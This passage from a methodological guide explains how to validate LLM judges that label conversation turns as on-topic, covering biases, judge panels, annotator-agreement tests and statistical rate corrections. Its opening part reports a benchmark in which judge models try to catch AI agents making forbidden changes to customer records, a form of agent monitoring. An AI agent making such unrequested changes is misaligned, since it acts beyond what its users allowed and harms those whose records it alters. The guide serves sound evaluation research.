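| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |

The policy document made no useful difference to the weaker models. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol became so strict that it failed most of the correct episodes, so catching all 11 forbidden changes is not a sign of good judgement. Eleven episodes is also a small sample, since a judge that catches a fifth of such episodes would still pass all 11 about 9% of the time.

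Im compares the judges with a simple rule that fails an episode if the agent changed a record when the task called for no change, or made no change when one was needed. The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes, but this was guaranteed because Im's definition of these cases includes an unexpected change. The rule also uses one fact from the benchmark's answer key that the judges didn't have. Its agreement with the human labels is a fairer measure, at 76.6% of episodes, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 73.7% without the policy.

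*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports consistent but biased judges on a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Two of the 21 judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test-retest reliability above 0.95. But when shown every pair in both orders, they chose the answer in one position about 69% and 63% of the time, respectively. An unbiased judge would choose each position half the time.

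An on-topic judge that wrongly labels complaints about trains as talk about bicycles may do so on every run. Reruns still help find turns where the definition is vague, because the judge's label is more likely to change on those.

### Checks for an on-topic judge

Google published guidance on auditing judges in October 2026. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), the guidance recommends running the judge several times on the same text, comparing it with human experts, and using more than one judge. For the comparison, Google advises using a score that corrects for chance, which would have revealed the problems with the judges of programming feedback. Researchers also need more specific checks to find out which utterances the judge gets wrong.

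#### Leniency towards "relevant"

Models often call too many search results relevant, and newer judges can still be lenient. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday tasks, used a judge to decide whether the agents' work met short true-or-false criteria. The judge passed 12 of the 76 criteria that annotators failed, and failed 16 of the 202 that annotators passed. Its specificity of 84% is far better than the programming-feedback judges' specificity, but single short criteria are also easier to check.

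The 84% may be too high for the benchmark as a whole, because the researchers sampled partly by the judge's verdict. If they took a larger share of its fails than of its passes, the sample contains too few of the failures the judge missed. The judge's leniency also varied by type of criterion. On safety criteria, annotators confirmed 81 of its 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails, so most of its errors there were too strict.

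The researcher can check an on-topic judge for leniency by hand-labelling a random sample of the turns it called on-topic and counting the digressions. A quicker test is to insert turns from unrelated conversations. A judge that calls these on-topic is too lenient, but one that rejects them may still miss natural digressions, which are harder to recognise.

A very small sample can miss a judge's errors. *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, from Google's Chrome for Developers site, recommends checking a judge on 30 to 50 hand-rated examples. If a fifth of them are off-topic, the sample contains only 6 to 10 digressions on which to test the judge.

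#### Shared words

A judge may respond to words from the topic description rather than the speaker's meaning. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, four people reviewed GPT-5 mini's grades for 250 answers. Agreement was high, but most discrepancies came from matching keywords or grading too leniently.

A researcher can use a simple keyword rule to check whether a judge relies on particular words. The rule labels a turn on-topic if it contains a listed word, such as "bicycle", "folding" or "wheels", and off-topic otherwise. The researcher then looks at the turns where the rule and the human label differ. For example, "The folding chairs don't fit in the hall" contains a listed word but is off-topic, while "Yes, that one" is on-topic and contains none. If the judge's errors are concentrated in these turns, it is probably relying on the words.

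Simple rules are also a useful baseline. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, asked models which of two customer-service calls had completed its task more successfully. Always choosing the shorter call matched people's choice 65% of the time, and none of the models, which were small by current standards, did better. Individual people matched the others' choice 84% of the time. Without the baseline, the best model's 64.7% could look like some understanding of the calls.

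#### Very short, very long and context-dependent turns

Chen and colleagues found that many of the moderators' sentences GPT-4o got wrong depended on context or were extremely long or short. Newer models can process much longer transcripts, but this doesn't help if the researcher's software cuts the transcript before it reaches the model.

Im found two clear cases of this. In some episodes, a second model checked the agent's proposed changes before they took effect. The software gave the checker the last 20 messages, cut each one to 800 characters, and kept only 8 messages if the total was still too long. In one episode, the checker repeatedly rejected a legitimate change because nothing it was shown confirmed that the order was still pending. The order's status was in the record, but at character 950, past the cutoff. In another, the customer had proved their identity in an early message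 that the software had dropped.

Rewording the prompt would not reveal such a fault, so the researcher should save the exact input the judge received and read the input behind each error. The researcher can also group the hand-labelled turns by length and by whether a person needed earlier turns to label them. If errors are common among the turns that need context, rerunning the judge on those turns with a longer history will show whether missing context is the cause. The researcher should also check the transcript given to the human annotators. Im found a similar cut in the annotators' material and fixed it before they began.

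#### Wording, order and formatting

Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, an essay for the Collective Intelligence Project, is mainly about the effects of prompt wording and option order. The order effect is now small in some strong models. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each position almost equally often. GPT-5.4 still chose one position about 58% of the time, and two small models in Züfle and colleagues' study chose the first of two long conversations about 90% of the time.

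Those tests compared two texts, whereas an on-topic judge labels one. The closest equivalent is to swap the order in which the prompt lists "on-topic" and "off-topic". The researcher can run the judge with both orders and count how many labels change, then do the same with a reworded question. This needs no human labels, so it can cover thousands of turns. If 5% of the labels change, at least one of the two versions is wrong on at least 2.5% of turns. The hand-labelled set can show which version is better.

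Judges' preference for longer answers has nearly disappeared by one measure but not by another. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik had models choose between answers and expanded versions of them. Llama and two Gemini models clearly preferred the longer version, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Soumik's test is more convincing because ordinary answers differ in many ways besides length.

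Soumik found that formatting had a larger effect, and most judges preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose. Nobody has shown that this preference affects on-topic labels, but it could matter in chatbot conversations, where the chatbot formats its turns and the user usually doesn't. Removing the formatting and running the judge again would reveal any effect.

#### Text from related models

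A judge may also favour text that it or a related model wrote. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared nine judges' scores with those of human experts on more than 5,000 answers. After accounting for differences in quality, it found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores to their own answers and to those of other models from the same company.

These were quality scores, and a yes-or-no question about the topic leaves less room for favouritism. Favouritism is most likely on borderline turns, for example when a chatbot answers a question about bicycles with general advice on exercise. A researcher can check for it by hand-labelling some turns from each chatbot in the corpus and comparing the judge's false on-topic rate for chatbots in its own family with its rate for the others. A difference could also arise because one chatbot's digressions are harder to spot. Running a judge from another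 company on the same turns helps separate the two explanations.

#### Panels of judges

Using several judges cancels out individual errors only if the judges make different errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The formula for turns from the same conversation also applies to judges, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges.

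| Dataset | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimous and wrong. More elaborate ways of combining the votes didn't help much.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A more varied panel can be less accurate. Six leading models combined with five small open ones were equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but their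 majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes or close calls in the human labels. If 55 of 100 people choose one label and all nine models choose the other, Kohli's method counts nine errors. This would make the judges' mistakes look more alike than they are. Even so, the models' agreement would not be evidence of what people would say.

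Google suggests that consensus between models can help a team notice, without immediate human review, when its evaluations get worse. Disagreement between models helps because it points to turns worth reading. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because the models may be making the same mistake. A team can check for shared mistakes by hand-labelling a random sample of the turns on which every judge agrees. Suppose three judges each miss 8 of the 20 off-topic utterances in the 100-utterance example. If their errors were independent, we would expect all three to miss only one or two of the same utterances. If all three miss the same 8, using three judges catches no more off-topic utterances than using one.

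Adding judges doesn't enlarge the hand-labelled sample. Three judges labelling the same 100 utterances still provide evidence about only those 100 utterances. Hossain and colleagues showed that treating every judge's vote as a separate observation can make a difference between two systems look statistically significant when it isn't. This happened in 28% of comparisons on one set of questions.

#### Groups of speakers

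A judge with good overall agreement can still do badly on one group of speakers. There is little direct evidence of this for on-topic labels, but transcript quality is one plausible cause. Züfle and colleagues transcribed the same customer-service calls with two speech-recognition programs. With one of their models, Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy in judging which call had gone better differed by about 17 percentage points between the two sets of transcripts. If speech recognition makes more errors with some accents, a judge that reads the transcripts may also make more errors about those speakers.

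Cutting turns to a fixed length can also affect groups unequally. In Im's data, 59% of the records the shop's agent looked up exceeded the 800-character limit, compared with 28% for the airline's agent. In a meeting, the same limit would remove more from people who speak at length.

Counting errors separately for each group takes many labels. With 20 off-topic turns from each of two groups, the 20-point difference between specificities of 0.8 and 0.6 would have a margin of error of about 28 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

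Rewriting turns takes fewer labels. The researcher rewrites a turn in another dialect or with the hesitations of a less fluent speaker, without changing its meaning, and runs the judge on both versions. If the label changes, the judge is responding to how the person speaks. This test can't detect errors caused by transcription, so the researcher also needs to compare some transcripts from each group with the recordings.

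## Deciding whether the judge can stand in for a human labeller

Once a researcher knows how often the judge errs and in which direction, they have to decide whether it can replace hand labelling. Researchers commonly argue that a judge is good enough if it agrees with people as closely as they agree with each other. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, describes such a judge as "performing at human level". The study's own judge met this standard when checking summaries for completeness, but not when checking them for conciseness or faithfulness to the transcript.

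Researchers often apply this standard loosely, and a judge can meet it and still be a poor substitute for a person.

### A topic tagger and a study of disagreement

Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, had a model sort requests for advice into seven broad topics. This is close to on-topic labelling, but with seven choices instead of two. Two people labelled 100 of the requests without seeing the model's answers. Their kappa with each other was 0.72, and the model's kappa with each of them was 0.61. The model disagreed with each person on about 33 requests, while the people disagreed with each other on 24. With 100 requests, each kappa is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, so the gap could be partly luck. Still, the check doesn't show that the model matches a person, although Baek and colleagues call the result "inside-the-envelope".

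The rule for six other labels, which describe the chatbot's replies, was even looser. The model passed if its agreement with at least one of the two people was no lower than their agreement with each other, and it passed on five of the six labels. A model exactly as good as the people would pass about two times in three, because each of the three pairs is equally likely to have the highest agreement and the model fails only when that pair is the two people. A worse model can also pass if its labels follow one person's labelling habits.

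*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines what chatbots do when a user disputes an answer. A judge labelled whether the chatbot maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim. The judge's kappa with one expert was 0.52 on 320 replies. A second expert labelled 100 of those replies, and the two experts' kappa was 0.54. Alnasser and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty comes from the fine distinctions between labels and isn't specific to the judge.

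Another of the study's figures contradicts this. The experts gave the same label to 69 of the 100 shared replies, and the judge matched them on only 44.9% of those, or 31. On the 31 replies where the experts disagreed, the judge could match at most one of them. Its average agreement with the two experts on the shared replies was therefore at most 46.5%, compared with 69% between the experts. The two kappas look alike only because the judge's also covers another 220 replies, on which the judge must have done much better. The study doesn't explain why the shared replies were so much harder for the judge.

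When the researchers merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", the judge matched 85.2% of the labels on which the experts agreed. This gives some support for using the judge with the merged labels, but it doesn't test whether the judge can tell "maintained" from "modified". The study's main finding, that chatbots maintain their claim in 65% of replies, depends on that distinction. A researcher should calculate both agreement figures on the same utterances, and separately check how often the judge disagrees with human labellers who agree with each other.

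### How equal agreement can mislead

When human labellers often disagree, a poor judge can agree with them as well as they agree with each other. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts who rated conversations for skills such as conflict resolution had kappas of 0.45 to 0.64 with each other. A model agreed with them about as well, and the researchers then relied on the model alone. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* is a more extreme case. On two of its three tasks, the judge's scores correlated at only 0.17 and 0.16 with the average of three people's scores. The researchers still concluded that, overall, the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Even if that is true, scores with a correlation of 0.17 are of little use.

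*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends using a judge only where people would agree substantially with each other, and otherwise labelling everything by hand or using a trusted automatic measure. If people disagree about which turns are on-topic, that is first a reason to clarify the definition, because hand labels made under a vague definition will be unreliable too.

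The choice of reference label also matters, because a majority label is more reliable than one person's. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of mathematics tutoring, four judges had kappas of 0.79 to 0.91 with the majority label of three people on one set of 100 dialogues, while pairs of people averaged 0.51. The majority label's greater reliability explains part of this gap, as it does for the work labels on ChatGPT messages (0.83 against 0.66). *Rating the Pitch* argues that nobody can expect a judge to agree with people more than people agree with each other, but all four judges in *MisconceptDialogue* did.

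He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured the size of this effect on ratings of software. Nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. They agreed with one another at 0.23 on Krippendorff's alpha, and a judge agreed with their median rating at 0.28, so the judge seemed to do better than the students. But comparing each student with the median of the other eight gave 0.40, which is higher than the judge's score, though with 124 pieces of code the difference could be due to chance. In all nine comparisons across three software tasks, the best judge from the original study did worse overall than a held-out person. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

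Some judges do well in this kind of comparison. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), a model and five human sources rated how well people communicated with patients. The model's correlation with the human consensus ranked third of the six.

A judge can also agree with two people as often as they agree with each other, but make different errors. If the two people disagree on 10 utterances in 100 and their differences are evenly split, their on-topic rates are the same. If the judge disagrees with each of them just as often, but always by labelling utterances on-topic, its rate is 10 points higher.

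A judge may also reproduce one person's reading of the rules. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), two annotators agreed on 76 of 100 items, and a panel of judges agreed with the first on 76 and with the second on 90. So on the 24 items where the annotators disagreed, the panel sided with the second at least 14 times and with the first at most 5 times. If the second annotator was more lenient, the panel's labels will be lenient too.

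A judge's measured agreement with humans can depend on which people did the rating. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings of the same summaries by three experts and five crowd-workers. The correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd-workers. The experts had a round of reconciling their ratings and the crowd-workers did not, so the gap doesn't show that the crowd-workers were less able.

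### The Alternative Annotator Test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) replaces informal argument with a statistical test of whether the judge can stand in for a human labeller. The test compares the judge with one human labeller at a time, using the other labellers' labels as the standard for both. It needs at least three human labellers and usually 50 to 100 items, though the standard version can work with as few as 30.

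1. Leave out one person, *j*. For each utterance, calculate the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as person *j*.
2. Let ρ_judge be the proportion of utterances on which the judge's share is at least as high as person *j*'s, and ρ_person the proportion on which person *j*'s share is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count towards both.
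3. Choose a margin ε to allow for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd-workers.
4. Test whether ρ_judge is greater than ρ_person − ε. For each utterance, let *d* be 1 if person *j* matches the others better, −1 if the judge does, and 0 for a tie. With *n* utterances, a mean *d̄* and a standard deviation *s*, the test statistic is *t* = (*d̄* − ε) / (*s*/√*n*). A sufficiently negative *t* counts as a win for the judge.
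5. Repeat for every person and correct for the number of tests. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with 0.05*k* / (*m*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*)). It accepts every p-value up to the last one that is within its limit. For three people the limits are about 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027.
6. The winning rate ω is the number of people the judge beats divided by *m*. The judge passes if ω is at least 0.5.

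#### A worked example

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla label 100 utterances as on-topic or off-topic. They all agree on 80. Of the other 20, Ana disagrees with the other two on 5, Ben on 5 and Carla on 10. The judge's label differs from theirs on 8 of the 80 they agree on. Where one person disagrees, the judge's label matches the majority on 4 of Ana's 5, 3 of Ben's 5 and 8 of Carla's 10.

| Left out | Person matches the others better | Judge matches the others better | Tied | p-value, ε = 0.10 | p-value, ε = 0.15 |
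|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 4 | 88 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Ben | 8 | 3 | 89 | 0.066 | 0.002 |
| Carla | 8 | 8 | 84 | 0.007 | <0.001 |

For Ana, *d̄* is (8 − 4)/100 = 0.04 and *s* is 0.346, so with a margin of 0.10, *t* is (0.04 − 0.10)/0.0346 = −1.73. Without the correction, the judge would beat Ana and Carla and pass with ω = 2/3. With the correction, it beats only Carla and fails with ω = 1/3. With a margin of 0.15, it beats all three and passes with ω = 1.

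So the same labels fail with the margin for crowd-workers but pass with the margin for skilled annotators. The researcher should choose the margin before seeing the results, and report it.

In this example, with three people and two possible labels, an utterance affects the result only when the judge disagrees with all three people or agrees with two of them against the third. Every other utterance is a tie. Carla is the easiest to beat because she is most often the odd one out. Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could make a judge look good by choosing weak labellers, so they ask researchers to publish the agreement between the human labellers alongside the result.

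They also propose averaging ρ_judge over all the human labellers as a score for comparing judges. The average here is 0.92, but that includes all the ties.

Ties create a more serious problem when one label is rare. Suppose three people agree perfectly on 100 utterances, 95 of them on-topic. A judge that always answers "on-topic" loses to each person on 5 utterances and ties on the rest. Even with the strictest of the three margins, 0.10, each p-value is about 0.012, so this useless judge passes with ω = 1. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version of the test for uneven labels, which a researcher looking for rare digressions should use. The problem would also show in the judge's specificity, which is 0.

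#### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets, ranging from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. With a plain prompt and all the data, nearly every model passed on four datasets, but none passed on two others. In one of those two, people compared two conversations with chatbots.

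The task most like on-topic labelling was answering yes-or-no questions about how articles frame climate change. Five of the six models passed on that task. GPT-4o matched the majority label on 80% of items and beat all four annotators, who agreed with one another on 79%.

A good model usually needed fewer than 100 items to pass the test with a margin of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with a margin of 0.1. Failing on a small sample is therefore weak evidence that a judge is worse than people, because the test may have had too little data.

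### When few utterances have labels from the same people

Researchers often divide the labelling so each person reads only part of the sample. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six annotators check whether chatbot replies broke particular rules. They worked in pairs, and each pair had 30 replies in common. The judge's kappa with people was 0.71 and people's kappa with each other was 0.76, so the study describes the judge as about as consistent with people as they are with each other. But the 0.76 comes from only 90 replies and is uncertain by about 0.14 in either direction.

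This uncertainty can lead to a wrong decision. Suppose two people would agree on 85% of utterances in the long run and the judge would agree with a person on 80%. If the researcher has 1,000 labelled utterances but only 50 were labelled by both people, the judge will appear to match or beat human-human agreement about one time in six. With 200 labelled by both, that falls to about one in 25. Adding utterances that only one person labels hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty is in the human-human figure.

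Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, designed a test for samples where each item has at least three human labels but not always from the same people. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's label, and measures agreement before and after. It repeats this on many resamples of the items. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples,

*R*_mixed − *R*_human + 0.1 × (1 − *R*_human) > 0,

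where *R* is Krippendorff's alpha. The last term allows disagreement to rise by up to 10%. Two of the three pairs in a mixed panel include the judge, so the judge may disagree with people roughly 15% more often than they disagree with each other.

This is a strict test. The judge in the example with Ana, Ben and Carla would fail it, because the judge disagrees with a person on 16.3% of utterances on average, about 23% more than the 13.3% on which pairs of people disagree. The judge that always answers "on-topic" would also fail, because when people agree perfectly, any disagreement between the judge and a person is too much.

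In simulations, the test worked about as well when each person labelled a single item as when everyone labelled everything. With 100 items and four possible labels, it passed 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the people, and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. The test needs more items when the labels are yes-or-no. When human agreement was below 0.1, even a judge that answered at random sometimes passed, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

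They also tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best of several prompts for each combination. The second figure is probably somewhat too high, because choosing the best result favours prompts that did well by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. No model passed on a few of the datasets, so even a strong model needs testing on the task at hand.

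One image dataset had independent correct labels, which made it possible to check the test itself. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

### When one researcher labelled everything

Many studies have only one labeller, so there is no agreement between humans to compare with, and neither test can be run in its usual form. The researcher can still measure how often the judge matches their own labels, but cannot conclude that other people would accept those labels or that the judge is as good as a second person.

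A judge's measured agreement with a human can depend on which human did the labelling. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators agreed on 87.8% of 49 shared claims, then labelled further claims separately. Three judges agreed with one annotator on 80% to 90% of claims and with the other on 90% to 95%. The two samples contained mostly different claims, so the difference between annotators may not explain the whole gap, but a study with only the second annotator would have reported the higher figures.

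A lone labeller should also work without seeing the judge's answers. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), the only annotator saw the judge's verdicts, so the paper rightly treats its kappa as an upper bound. The same concern applies to MSI-Bench, where annotators saw the judge's evidence.

The easiest improvement is to have someone else use the written definition to label 50 to 100 of the utterances. If nobody is available, the researcher can relabel a shuffled sample after a few weeks without looking at the first labels. Differences between the two sets of labels show how much of the judge's apparent error could be the researcher's own inconsistency, though they can't reveal a misreading the researcher makes both times.

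Calderon and colleagues also describe a version of their test for a single expert, which compares the judge with some non-experts by scoring each against the expert's labels. This suits a researcher who would otherwise hire assistants, because it tests whether the judge applies the researcher's definition as well as the assistants would. The assistants need proper instructions, or the test will be too easy for the judge to pass.

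### Utterances on which people reasonably differ

Some disagreements are slips that labellers can correct by rereading the utterance. Others arise because labellers set different thresholds. In *BAIT* (2026), two annotators looked for signs of negativity bias in 50 news articles. One marked 24 articles and the other 11, with a kappa of 0.47. That is the highest kappa possible with those totals, so the first annotator must have marked all 11 of the second's articles and 13 more. They agreed on the clearest cases but differed on how much bias an article needed to be marked. If on-topic labels showed a similar pattern, the definition would need a sentence on how relevant an utterance must be to count as on-topic.

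Labellers usually settle disagreements by adjudication, where they discuss each case or a third person decides. They should do this before seeing the judge's labels. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in chatbot conversations, annotators went back to the cases where they had differed from the judge, read its label and reasons, and decided whether the label was acceptable. Kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.91. The second figure shows only that people could accept most of the judge's labels after reading its reasons, and *DyMT-ESB* warns that it doesn't measure independent agreement.

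After adjudication, some utterances may still have two defensible labels. When Jonas says that Mara's commute would be easier if she moved house, one labeller may read this as an argument against buying a bicycle and another as a change of subject. Forcing a single label would treat a defensible reading as an error. The researcher can instead mark the utterance as contested, keep the original labels, and score the judge separately on contested and uncontested utterances.

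In the example with Ana, Ben and Carla, the judge is right on 72 of the 80 uncontested utterances (90%) and agrees with the majority on 15 of the 20 contested ones. If 66 of the uncontested utterances are on-topic, the overall on-topic rate is 66% when all the contested ones count as off-topic and 86% when they all count as on-topic. How the study counts contested utterances affects its result more than which of two good judges it uses.

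A judge can look better than people on contested items without being better. On the code summaries that raters disputed most, He and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the raters' median was 0.41 to 0.45, while the raters' agreement with one another was close to zero. But a held-out person showed a similar lead when put in the judge's place. When items are chosen because certain people disagree on them, those people are bound to score badly, so anyone else looks better by comparison.

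Groups of labellers may also disagree with each other. Ximena thought her anger at maths was on-topic, but the teachers' definition made it off-task. If most of the labellers are teachers, a judge that always follows the teachers' reading can pass either test, even if every student disagrees. Omar and colleagues suggest running their test separately for each group when the judge has to represent them all. For Ximena's class, that would require labels from at least three teachers and three students on every utterance in the sample.

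## Correcting the on-topic rate for the judge's errors

Many studies use a judge to estimate a rate, such as the share of turns that are on-topic. An imperfect judge usually gets this rate wrong, however many turns it labels, because it makes more errors in one direction than in the other. Researchers can use the hand-labelled set to correct the rate, but the corrected figure is often far less certain than the size of the corpus suggests.

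### How the errors bias the rate

The judge's raw rate *r* follows the equation behind Jain and colleagues' regression for lenient judges. With *g* for the true on-topic rate, *s* for sensitivity and *t* for specificity,

*r* = *g* × *s* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *t*).

The judge in the 100-utterance example has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, which gives these raw rates:

| True on-topic rate | Judge's raw rate | Bias |
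|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | +31 points |
| 50% | 67.5% | +17.5 points |
| 80% | 84% | +4 points |
| 95% | 92% | −3 points |

The two kinds of error cancel only when the true rate is (1 − *t*) / (2 − *s* − *t*), which is about 89% for this judge. The judge overstates the on-topic rate when the true rate is below that value and understates it when the true rate is above.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

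Solving the equation for *g* gives

*g* = (*r* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to language-model judges and add a confidence interval in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

Suppose the 100 hand-labelled turns come from January's meetings, and the judge then marks 70% of the turns in a large corpus of later meetings as on-topic. The corrected rate is (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30/0.55, or about 55%.

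The uncertainty comes from three estimated numbers: the raw rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. Each adds its own sampling variance, multiplied by the square of how strongly it moves the result. With *N* turns in the corpus, *n*₀ off-topic hand labels and *n*₁ on-topic ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*r*(1 − *r*)/*N* + (1 − *g*)² *t*(1 − *t*)/*n*₀ + *g*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁] / (*s* + *t* − 1)².

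In a large corpus the first term is close to zero. The second is 0.00248 and the third 0.00018, so about 93% of the variance comes from the 20 off-topic labels. Dividing the total by 0.55² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 9.4 percentage points, and a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 73%. That interval includes 50%, so the researcher can't say whether most turns were on-topic, even if the judge labelled a million of them.

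With 50 hand labels of each kind, the interval would narrow to about 13 points either side.

#### Adjustments for small samples

The simple interval can be unreliable when the error rates come from a few dozen labels. Lee and colleagues therefore add one correct and one incorrect label to the counts behind each error rate. In the example, this changes specificity from 12/20 to 13/22 and sensitivity from 76/80 to 77/82. A judge that made no errors in the sample therefore doesn't get an estimated error rate of zero. They also adjust the raw rate in a similar way, but this has no visible effect in a large corpus.

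They also shift the centre of the interval, because an error in the estimated specificity changes the corrected rate more in one direction than in the other. If the true specificity were 0.78, the corrected rate would be 66%, but if it were 0.39, the rate would be 26%. With both adjustments, the example's interval runs from about 33% to 70%.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test items and 200 hand labels. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true rates from 0% to 100%. The usual interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates where the judge's errors nearly cancelled out. The adjusted interval contained it about 95% of the time at every rate.

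#### Choosing which labels to collect

For a fixed number of hand labels, some splits between on-topic and off-topic give a narrower interval than others. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of, for example, 10 labels of each kind. They use its error rates to set the final split at about

*n*₀ / *n*₁ = (1/*r* − 1) × √((1 − *t*) / (1 − *s*)).

The rule assigns more labels to the kind of turn that contributes more uncertainty. For the example judge and 100 labels, it assigns 55 to off-topic turns and 45 to on-topic turns, which gives a margin of 12.4 points. An equal split gives 12.7 points, and the best possible split, 65 off-topic and 35 on-topic, gives 12.2. The rule's split differs from the best one because the rule assumes a sensitivity and specificity close to 1, but this widens the margin by only 0.2 points. Having well over 20 off-topic labels matters much more than the exact split.

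Finding the off-topic turns is harder, because nobody knows a turn's true label before reading it. Picking them from the turns the judge labelled off-topic would overstate the judge's specificity, as the unweighted stratified sample did. The safe method is to draw turns at random until the sample includes enough off-topic ones. But a random sample of hand labels already gives an estimate of the on-topic rate, which the Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't use.

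### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does use it. The researcher hand-labels a random sample of the corpus, subtracts the judge's label from the human label for each turn, and adds the average difference to the judge's raw rate. If people call 55 of 100 random turns on-topic and the judge calls 70 of the same 100 on-topic, the average difference is −15 points, so a raw rate of 70% becomes 55%.

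A later version, PPI++, starts from the human rate in the sample and adjusts it by a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's rate in the corpus and its rate in the sample:

corrected rate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate in corpus − judge's rate in sample).

The software chooses the λ that minimizes the variance of the estimate. If the judge is useless, λ is close to 0 and the estimate is close to the on-topic rate in the hand-labelled set.

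Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that when the labelled items are a random sample, basic prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. They also showed that, for yes-or-no labels, no standard method beats PPI++ in large samples. Applying their formulas to 100 random turns from the later meetings gives these margins:

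| Method | 95% margin around 55% |
|---|---|
| Hand labels alone, without the judge | ±9.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±13.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±8.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±7.8 points |

With this judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction would give a less precise estimate of the on-topic rate than the hand labels alone.

In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of the basic method. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ ones. They also tested the methods on people's choices between two chatbots' answers, with 41 to 49 human labels per comparison. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. But the human labels alone would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points by the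 standard formula, so these judges, which were not much better than chance, added nothing useful.

### When to label more turns by hand

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* expresses the judge's value as a number of extra hand labels. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's, *n* hand labels in a corpus of *N* turns are worth

*n* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*)).

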